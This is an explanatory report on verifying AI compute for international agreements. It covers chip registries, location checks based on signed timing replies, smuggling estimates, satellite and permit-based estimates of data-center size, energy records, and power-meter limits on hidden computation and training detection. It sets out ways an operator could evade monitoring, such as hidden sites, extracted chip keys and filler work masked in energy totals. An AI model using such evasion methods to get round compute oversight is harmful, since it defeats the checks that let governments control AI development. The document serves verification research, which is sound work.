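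Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't establish where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of the largest data centers, compiled by finding the buildings, accounts for only 15% of the 20.2 million.

The total has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4 million H100-equivalents, so if that growth continued, the total would have reached nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. In October, Epoch AI also published estimates from customs records, which show which countries received the chips but not who owns them. By these estimates, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including its domestically made chips.

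### How a registry would work

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements, and seven included a registry of chip locations. Their own version tracks each chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to installation in a monitored data center. By default, it forbids sales to anyone outside the system.

Such a registry would need an entry for every chip and rules for changing it:

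- **Manufacture:** the maker gives each chip a serial number and registers it before it leaves the factory.
- **Sale:** the seller and the buyer both report the transfer, and the registry changes the owner only if their reports match.
- **Installation:** the owner reports which building the chip is in, and reports again if it moves.
- **Retirement:** the owner proves that it has destroyed the chip. Otherwise it could report working chips as broken and send them to a secret site.

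Inspectors would verify the entries by picking some at random and asking to see the chips. If 1% of an owner's chips are missing, 300 checks have a 95% chance of revealing at least one of them.

Spot checks cannot find chips that never entered the registry, so the verifier would also compare the entries with the manufacturers' records. TSMC has records of how many chips it packaged, and Nvidia has records of how many it shipped. A chip designer that wanted to leave 50,000 chips out of the registry would need TSMC to omit them from its records too.

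Investigators have already made comparisons like these using existing records. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but that Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the missing 50,000 in its tally of alleged smuggling, though its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. With a gap that large, ten random checks against a full registry would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

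Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion. Customs offices sometimes classify the same goods differently, so the gap justifies investigation but does not prove smuggling.

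### Location verification

Between inspections, a registry depends on what owners report. Location verification would provide some evidence from the chip itself. A verifier's server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its built-in secret key, as it does for software receipts, and sends it back. The verifier measures how long this takes.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem nearer, because nothing travels faster than light.

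Timing a chip's reply, signed with the chip's own key, would let a verifier detect that someone had shipped it from Malaysia to China without sending an inspector. The reply would also show that a chip with that key still exists and works. But networks add delays, so the timing can only place the chip within a region, not a particular building, and the reply does not show who owns or uses the chip. A chip that never connects to the internet cannot reply. Some honest owners keep their data centers offline for security, so the verifier would have to send someone to look. An owner who managed to extract the key could also leave a different machine in Malaysia to answer for the missing chip.

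### What exists in December 2026

No general registry of AI chips exists, though parts of one do. The closest American bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 and which is now part of the Senate's version of the annual defense authorization bill. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that a chip had gone somewhere other than its intended destination.

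The bill would also allow the department to keep a record of the location and user of each exported chip. This registry would cover only exports, so it would leave out most of the world's AI compute, which is in the United States.

The Commerce Department already holds export licence applications, which name the buyer and the number of chips, but it keeps them confidential. Sellers need a licence only for certain destinations, so most sales to American and allied customers leave no such record. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes draft rules for an AI chip notification requirement, which would expand the government's records.

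In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that data-center owners can install to monitor their chips, including their locations. Installation is optional, so the software mainly helps honest owners. Nvidia also inspects some large installations. One $120 million order, arranged by a broker who appears in Epoch AI's tally of alleged smugglers, was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff.

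### Chips that the records miss

If a registry opened in 2027, tens of millions of chips would already be in use. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that owners would declare most of them when an agreement took effect, and that inspectors would have to search for the rest. Unregistered chips would be a shrinking share of the world's compute, because chip sales grow so fast that the last two years' shipments make up most of it. But their number would not fall until they wore out.

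Smuggled chips are the hardest to account for. US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a licence, so smugglers buy them elsewhere and ship them in. Epoch AI has estimated this trade in two ways.

One estimate of chip smuggling starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or left legitimate channels by the end of 2025. It then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade (plausible range 10–80%), which gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody knows the true detection rate for chips, so the assumed rate is based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. This rate affects the result more than any other input.

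For the other estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Adding the chips that buyers import without a dealer gives about 700,000. Both estimates have long upper tails, and combining them gives a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI compute.

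Other researchers have reached similar totals with similar data. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it described the data as patchy and probably unreliable. None of these estimates covers where the chips went after the sale, so a verifier cannot count those chips toward any particular operator's capacity.

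Sales records overstate the computing power in use, mainly because of the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were running. The rest were in warehouses, with server makers, or in data centers still waiting for power. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that no longer work, but it expects the effect to be small because most chips are new.

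### The untraced chips as training runs

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner. Some belong to known companies such as Tesla, which reported having 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in 2025. Others belong to smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, and treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

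On the assumptions of the earlier worked example (90 days at 40% utilisation), a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 32,000 chips for the whole period. The same assumptions give these figures for the untraced chips:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Runs of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled to China, low estimate | 290,000 | 9.0 × 10^26 | 9 |
| Smuggled to China, median | 660,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 21 |
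| Smuggled to China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 5.0 × 10^27 | 50 |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's remainder | 1 million | 3.1 × 10^27 | 31 |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 3.5 × 10^27 | 35 |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 1.0 × 10^28 | About 100 |

The table's rows overlap. Epoch AI thinks most smuggled chips passed through server makers and smaller cloud companies, so its ownership data would count them among the other owners. The table also shows the chips' total capacity, but nobody could use all of it for one training run, because the chips belong to many owners in many places and a large run needs chips with fast connections to one another.

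The number of operations could be about twice as high if the developer trained at lower precision. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, an H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about double the speed in the worked example. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed to convert other chips into H100-equivalents because major AI companies now use 8-bit numbers in training as well as inference.

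The sales records are far too coarse to rule out a secret run of 10^26 operations. Such a run needs 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of the 20.2 million, and estimates from revenue and average prices are nowhere near that accurate. Even the limit of a million is uncertain, because an error of five percentage points in the five largest owners' share would change the number of unexplained chips by another million.

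The figures are more useful for checking much larger claims. A hidden cluster of 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would have needed a quarter of all the AI chips ever sold, which is inconsistent with the suppliers' records unless several large companies helped to hide it.

### Owners and users

Companies often use chips they don't own. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, according to its *FAQ* on ownership. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably to more than a million, but the two companies own very little of that hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

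Several companies can stand between a chip's owner and its user. At a data center in Abilene, Texas, Oracle buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI runs its models there. Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. A registry with one owner per chip would record only the first company in such a chain, so a verifier would need the rental contracts to identify the user.

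A chip's user can also change without the chip moving. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal could have increased Anthropic's computing power by up to 30% from its level at the end of 2025, but a registry would still have listed the same chips with the same owner in the same building. The registry also would not change if Anthropic switched the chips from training to serving customers.

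## Finding data centers and estimating their size from outside

Sales records give a rough idea of how many chips a company owns but not where they are. Large AI data centers are easy to see, though, and outsiders can estimate from a building's exterior how much power it can use and how many chips that power would support. Epoch AI does this for a public catalogue of large sites and publishes its method.

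### Finding the building

Most searches start with written sources. Epoch AI goes through company announcements, local news, social media and existing lists of data centers, then looks for permits. In the United States a developer usually needs local approval for construction, water use and air pollution, and many local governments put the applications online. Air permits are especially useful because almost every data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and the application lists their number and size. Operators often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power. That estimate can be too low for the largest AI sites, which increasingly have less backup.

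If the researchers know only the county, they search satellite images of it. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI found a large area of freshly cleared land in Madison County and recognised the design of the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers while looking for a Meta site in New Albany, Ohio.

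From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, but it has rows of cooling units with fans, rows of generators and an electrical substation nearby. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These signs vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations are sometimes indoors because of the heat.

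Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have pixels 10 metres wide, small enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

### From cooling to power to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling equipment has to keep up with its power use. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how cooling capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and size of its fans, and the space it takes up. It then calculates:

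IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model estimated the total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

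The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover the rest of each server and the other computing equipment on the site. For Nvidia's GB200 servers, their product is about 1.74. A chip rated at 1,200 watts therefore needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, so 100 megawatts supports about 48,000 chips.

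Researchers seldom know which chips are inside, so Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months earlier. A wrong guess can cause a large error. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 276,000 H100-equivalents on 340 megawatts for the xAI data center in Memphis, or about 810 per megawatt. The newer Colossus 2 nearby has about 1,180 per megawatt, so someone who assumed the older mix of chips there would underestimate its computing power by almost a third.

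### Colossus 2 and its owner's statements

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceX, which took over xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* sets out what researchers saw at the site alongside the figures that SpaceX gave investors when it prepared to sell shares to the public:

| Date | What the researchers saw | What SpaceX disclosed | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW; gas turbines not fully connected | | |
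| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | About 110,000 chips, 210 MW | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | A large new cooling array in operation | Another 110,000 chips, 220 MW | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, power for about 900 MW | At least 220,000 more chips, over 400 MW | 946 MW |

The estimates in the last column depend on the owner's figures. SpaceX's three disclosures add up to 830 megawatts, which Epoch AI takes to mean the power of the servers alone. Adding Epoch AI's usual 14% for other computing equipment gives 946 megawatts. The independent estimates, based on the cooling and the turbines, are 5–10% lower. This makes SpaceX's account believable, but a check this rough would not catch an owner who exaggerated by 10%.

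Satellite images can help catch large exaggerations. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI's researchers found only about 350 megawatts of cooling in a satellite image, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI now estimates the site's IT power that month at 239 megawatts, so some of the cooling was probably installed before the chips it was meant for.

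Whether Colossus 2 has reached a gigawatt since then depends on what one counts. The June estimate is 830 megawatts for the servers, 946 for all the computing equipment, and about 1,320 for the whole facility if Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 applies. The largest figure is about 60% above the smallest, so a verifier has to ask which one an owner means. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Colossus 2 second by IT power in November 2026, behind a site of about 1,037 megawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

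SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of its share-sale documents, puts the combined "compute power" of Colossus 1 and 2 at about 1.0 gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together have roughly 1.13 gigawatts of server power with the June expansion and 0.73 without it, so SpaceX's figure is plausible if it counted most of the expansion.

SpaceX also told investors that xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". Satellite images do not show how the chips are connected or what they are running, so they cannot be used to check this claim. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and shares Colossus 2 with SpaceX's own AI business and Cursor, a maker of programming software. A verifier who assumed that SpaceX used all the compute at both sites would greatly overestimate how much it has for its own models.

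### Checking construction claims

Satellite images are particularly good for checking whether construction is on schedule. In October 2024 Khazna, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that it had started building a 100-megawatt site in Ajman. An image from the day before shows disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished on April 3, less than three weeks earlier, and that the steel still looked incomplete in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but its original plan to have the site operational by the third quarter of 2025 was also unrealistic. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the completion date for the first phase.

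Images can also show whether an operator is following its permits. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus 1, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints from residents, the company began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines authorities had approved by then.

### How large the errors are

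Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half what Epoch AI's model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, errors have been smaller, with the model's estimates between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of these figures, so the comparison overstates the model's accuracy. Epoch AI more cautiously estimates that four out of five IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

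Suppose a verifier used only cooling equipment to estimate the size of a site like Colossus 2, and arrived at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If that estimate were too high by a factor of 1.4, about 320,000 of them would not exist. In the earlier worked example, a training run of 10^26 operations needed about 32,000 chips for 90 days, so the error at this one site would equal the chips needed for ten such runs at once.

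Misidentifying the equipment can cause worse errors. Epoch AI's researchers first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The cooling model does not work on Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips.

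The best protection against error is to have several sources. For Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI site in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power of each building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Satellite images alone are of limited use for tracking compute because, as Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024, it is hard to tell from them the number and type of chips or how much power they use. By adding permits and company filings, Epoch AI gets estimates that are good enough to compare large companies, though still too rough to expose a single hidden training run.

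Epoch AI's catalogue is also incomplete. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 of the largest American data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and an estimated 15% of the world's AI compute. By November 6, 2026, Epoch AI put coverage at 45%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 78%. The catalogue generally includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will use at least about 100 megawatts when complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Many sites are smaller than that, and together they could hold a lot of chips.

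### Sites below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They reason that cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and that a 10-megawatt AI data center can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building is suspicious. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 0.1 megawatts, the equipment fits into a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air-conditioning units.

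The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one program, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that classifies buildings as data centers or not. It recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts, not that smaller sites are undetectable. More effort or better images might find them.

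Recognising a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. If software wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search through a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, and Epoch AI usually starts from a tip.

If the 10-megawatt limit is about right, the number of sites to check is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, with 70% confidence. That was probably an undercount because their data lacked many Chinese and company-owned sites, and companies have built many more data centers since. Most of these sites would have nothing to do with frontier AI. Still, an international inspectorate could realistically visit a thousand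 buildings, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 that Pilz and Heim estimated above 0.1 megawatts.

A site below the limit can still exceed a regulatory threshold. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s drawing about 5 megawatts would perform 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations in the same period would take more than 30 megawatts, so a single site that did so should be visible if nobody tries to hide it.

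### Official energy data

Electricity records could in principle reveal sites that satellites miss. Several official schemes collect them:

| Scheme | Who reports | How often | What they report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power | Yearly, by May 15 for the previous year | Floor area, installed power, energy, water and reused heat for each site | Totals by country and for the EU |
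| US survey of electric utilities (EIA-861) | Utilities | Yearly | Electricity sales to homes, businesses and industry | Figures for each utility, without customers' names |
| US power plant survey (EIA-923) | Power plants of at least 1 megawatt connected to the grid | Monthly or yearly | Electricity generated and fuel used | Figures for each plant |
| US survey of commercial buildings (CBECS) | A sample of buildings | Every several years | Size, equipment and energy use | National and regional tables, anonymous records |
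| US hourly grid monitor (EIA-930) | Grid operators | Hourly | Demand across a region | Regional totals |

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy-statistics agency, runs the four American surveys. The EU scheme is the most useful for compute accounting because it collects figures for individual data centers, and its 500-kilowatt minimum is far below what satellites can detect. But national authorities and the European Commission keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish some information, except for trade secrets, but exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection.

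Utilities and grid operators sometimes publish more than the surveys require. In July 2024 the Memphis utility, MLGW, marked two substations for Colossus 1 on a satellite image and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 megawatts. A later image showed another substation about the size of the larger one, so an analyst could guess that it would add about 150 megawatts. In May 2025 MLGW confirmed that xAI had requested another 150 megawatts, for a total of 300.

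The utility's records would have been little help with Colossus 2, because electricity that an operator generates for itself does not appear in a utility's sales. SpaceX generates the data center's power at a former power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends it to the buildings over its own lines, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects. Researchers have to find the turbines through air permits or images.

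Even when a data center buys from the grid, its power use does not identify it, because smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and bitcoin mines also run day and night. The EIA has identified 137 bitcoin mines in the United States, some using up to 500 megawatts.

A yearly total can still reveal a large new site. A 100-megawatt data center that runs all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, about as much as 80,000 American homes use. If a small utility's sales to businesses jumped by that much, anyone comparing two years' reports would notice and could then look for a new building.

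A data center's yearly electricity total does not show what its chips were computing. A company that trained a model for six months and served customers for the next six could use as much electricity as one that served customers all year. A six-week pause in training would lower a steady site's yearly total by at most 12%, and the company could easily make up the difference by adding chips or running other work. The figures also come late, since EU operators have until May 2027 to report the electricity they used in January 2026. Only power readings taken at least once a second might distinguish one kind of work from another.

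### Nondisclosure agreements

Local officials often know more about a data center than they can tell the public. Developers ask them to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project, sometimes without naming the company that will use the data center. In March 2026 Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to utility regulators in all 50 states asking for documents about such agreements and other limits on disclosing data centers' energy and water use. He was responding to press reports that owners and their clients had tried to limit what officials could share, according to his office's *Blumenthal Investigates Big Tech's Use of Non-Disclosure Agreements*. His letters do not establish how common the agreements are, but they show that the agreements reach the utilities whose records a verifier would want.

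Companies may be secretive about data centers for reasons unrelated to hiding AI work, such as keeping land prices down or avoiding protests. Blumenthal (2026), in *Letters from Ranking Member Blumenthal to Public Utility Commissions*, cites a figure from the research group Data Center Watch of $64 billion in projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition.

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills to stop agencies and local governments from signing these agreements. By late August 2026, only Delaware's legislature had passed a data center transparency measure, as Miller (2026) reported in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*. In Congress, Senator Dick Durbin's pending *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would require operators to report their energy and water use to the states or to federal agencies.

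A nondisclosure agreement mostly delays discovery of a 100-megawatt site, because a building that size is visible in satellite images. It is more effective at hiding who uses the building, which the images do not show. For sites below 10 megawatts, permits and utility records may be the only evidence, so an agreement could prevent discovery altogether.

### Deliberately hidden sites

So far the operators have not tried to hide their buildings. If one did, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that verifiers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their estimate is very uncertain, because little public research has examined deliberate hiding and nobody outside intelligence agencies knows how well those agencies can detect it. On the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations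 in 90 days, about three times California's threshold.

Data centers are probably easiest to miss where public records are poorest. Epoch AI's catalogue lists mostly American sites, partly because American local governments publish so many permits. A government that wanted to hide a data center could withhold its permits. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other parts of an agreement do, as developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. Inspectors can monitor every chip in a known building however low the compute limit becomes, but smaller buildings are harder to find and employ fewer people who might report them.

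## What power measurements show about the work inside

A verifier who has found a data center and estimated how many chips it holds still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Their electricity use is a clue, because every operation takes energy, and a meter on a power cable measures that energy without relying on the operator's software.

A power meter might help a verifier work out how much computation ran, and so how much of it is unexplained. It might also help show whether the chips were training a model or running one. So far, researchers have found power readings to be weak evidence of the amount of computation. The readings are much better evidence of the type, at least in simulations and small laboratory tests.

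### How much computation ran

A chip's power depends on its computation in a simple way:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

A chip's overhead is the energy it uses even when it isn't calculating, for example because current leaks through its transistors. If every operation used the same energy, a verifier could subtract the overhead from the measured energy, divide by the energy per operation and get the number of operations.

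The cost varies a lot, though. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. (Baker also led the RAND working paper on verification.) Transistors use energy mainly when they switch between 0 and 1, so an operation costs more when more of them switch. Four things affect this:

- The number format matters most. Multiplying 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying 8-bit numbers, and the most expensive format cost 13.5 times as much as the cheapest.
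- The values matter too, because multiplying by zero switches few transistors. They changed the cost by a factor of 1.88.
- Fetching numbers from more distant memory takes more energy. This made a difference of only 4% in these tests, but it would matter more in programs that fetch a lot of data and do little arithmetic on it.
- A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, which makes each operation more expensive. The researchers could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated a factor of about 1.5 from physics.

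In one experiment, a chip multiplied large tables of numbers in 60 combinations of format, values and memory location. The energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a roughly 25-fold range.

The range narrows if the verifier can confirm which number format the declared work used. For 16-bit numbers, a common choice in training, each operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, still a factor of two. If an A100 draws 300 watts, overhead takes between 60 and 101 watts, leaving between 199 and 240 watts for the calculations. At the higher energy per operation, 199 watts is enough for 91 trillion operations per second. At the lower, 240 watts is enough for 218 trillion. The verifier cannot tell from the power reading which of the two rates is right.

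### What the energy total can rule out

Kimpson and colleagues turned this uncertainty into a limit on hidden computation. It is the smaller of two amounts, each expressed as a fraction of what the machine could do if it ran the declared format at peak speed the whole time:

energy limit = (h × 1.09 + 0.13) ÷ 0.51

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

Here h is the share of peak capacity that the declared work uses. The other figures in the energy limit are in picojoules. The energy used by a 16-bit operation varies by up to 1.09, uncertainty in the overhead adds 0.13 for each operation the machine could have done, and the hidden operation that uses the least energy takes 0.51. The energy limit rises with h because more declared work makes the verifier's estimate of energy use more uncertain. The time limit falls with h because more declared work leaves the chip less time for other work. The factor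 of 2 is there because the A100's peak speed is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

The two limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. In that worst case, the verifier cannot rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times what the whole machine could have done in its declared format. Someone who knows only the energy total and the number format therefore cannot rule out anything that matters for compute accounting.

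But 1.16 is an upper bound. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all used as little energy as possible at the same time, which nobody has shown a real machine can do. Kimpson and colleagues also tested what is achievable by comparing pairs of runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair had the same declared work and used the same total energy, but one also did extra work. Every run with extra work passed the energy test, and the largest amount that went unnoticed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. That extra work was 8-bit filler, not a useful training run. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would be a lot of hidden work.

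The limit falls as the verifier learns more:

| What the verifier knows besides the energy total | Hidden computation it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also how much energy that work takes, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| Also that any hidden work would cost at least as much energy as measured AI work | 0.071 |
| Also that the chip stayed in use throughout | 0.059 |

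Re-running the declared work removes most of the doubt about how much energy it took, but only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage at which the operator's chips ran. Nobody has a method ready for finding these out, and without one the limit stays at about 1 however carefully the verifier re-runs the work. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips match the operator's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. With a gap of 0.2, the limit would be about 0.54.

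The drop to 0.071 comes from assuming that the operator's hidden work is useful. The earlier figures are based on the hidden operation that uses the least energy, an 8-bit multiplication by zero, which computes nothing. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model working on real text, and each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, five times as much as the multiplication by zero. They tested only two configurations and don't claim that all useful work uses that much energy. The final drop, to 0.059, comes from excluding the very low overhead of a chip that has not started work.

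A verifier could instead assume that anyone hiding a frontier training run would use 16-bit numbers. That assumption lowers the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66, or the second from 0.34 to 0.23. Epoch AI notes that major companies now use 8-bit numbers in training on newer chips, so the assumption is becoming less safe.

The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at peak speed. If the A100 results held for the whole data center, which nobody has tested, a limit of 0.41 would leave room for 3.2 × 10^26 hidden operations, three times California's threshold for a frontier model. With every restriction in place, the limit of 0.059 would leave room for 4.6 × 10^25. Checking 85% of the operator's chip-hours left room for almost exactly the same amount, so the power readings would do no better.

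A meter on the power cable would probably do worse than these figures, which come from an energy counter inside the chip. It would also measure losses in the power supply and some of the cooling, which vary and so add to the uncertain overhead. Nobody has yet worked out the limit for many chips that share one supply.

The energy total allows a much stricter test when an operator claims that some chips are idle than when it claims they are doing other work. With h at zero, the formula leaves about 26% of capacity (0.13 ÷ 0.51) that could be doing hidden work, or only about 5% if that work uses as much energy as the AI work that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

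### The rhythm of training

When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips each process a share of a batch of data, then exchange results before they all start the next batch. The chips draw roughly 30% less power while they exchange results than while they calculate. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because all the chips go through it together, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

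The swings are large enough to worry electricity companies. In May 2026 NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert about large loads. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the alert named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force oscillations onto the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, describes a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility. Dominion found power swings that repeated about every 2.5 seconds and at first mistook them for a grid stability problem. The swings came from data centers' workloads, but the measurements do not show whether those workloads were training.

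Power use during inference fluctuates irregularly, because a server that answers many users adds and drops requests at every step, and long questions arrive at random.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this difference to build a detector for a meter that measures a whole facility. The obvious test would look for a strong fluctuation at one fixed frequency. It works badly because the rhythm of a real training run drifts. Each step waits for the slowest chip, and an overheated chip or a congested network link can slow the run for anything from seconds to hours. The researchers therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, which have to follow faint signals as their frequency changes. It works on five minutes of readings at a time:

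1. The software cuts the readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece it calculates how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second. The result is a spectrogram, a chart of which frequencies were strong at which times.
2. It divides each strength by the median strength in the same piece and takes the logarithm. This contrast map shows how far each frequency stands out from the others, and a general rise or fall in the building's power doesn't affect it.
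3. It looks for the best path through the map, choosing one frequency for each piece. A path gains points for contrast and loses one point for each step it moves to a neighbouring frequency, so the best path usually follows a strong signal that changes slowly.

score = (total contrast along the path − number of steps moved) ÷ number of pieces

There are 23^36 possible paths, but the Viterbi algorithm, a standard technique, finds the best one without trying them all. Even random fluctuations produce a best path, and the researchers' example of inference scored 0.73. The detector therefore raises an alarm only if the score is above about 0.91. The researchers set this threshold so that only 1% of simulated readings without a large training run would exceed it.

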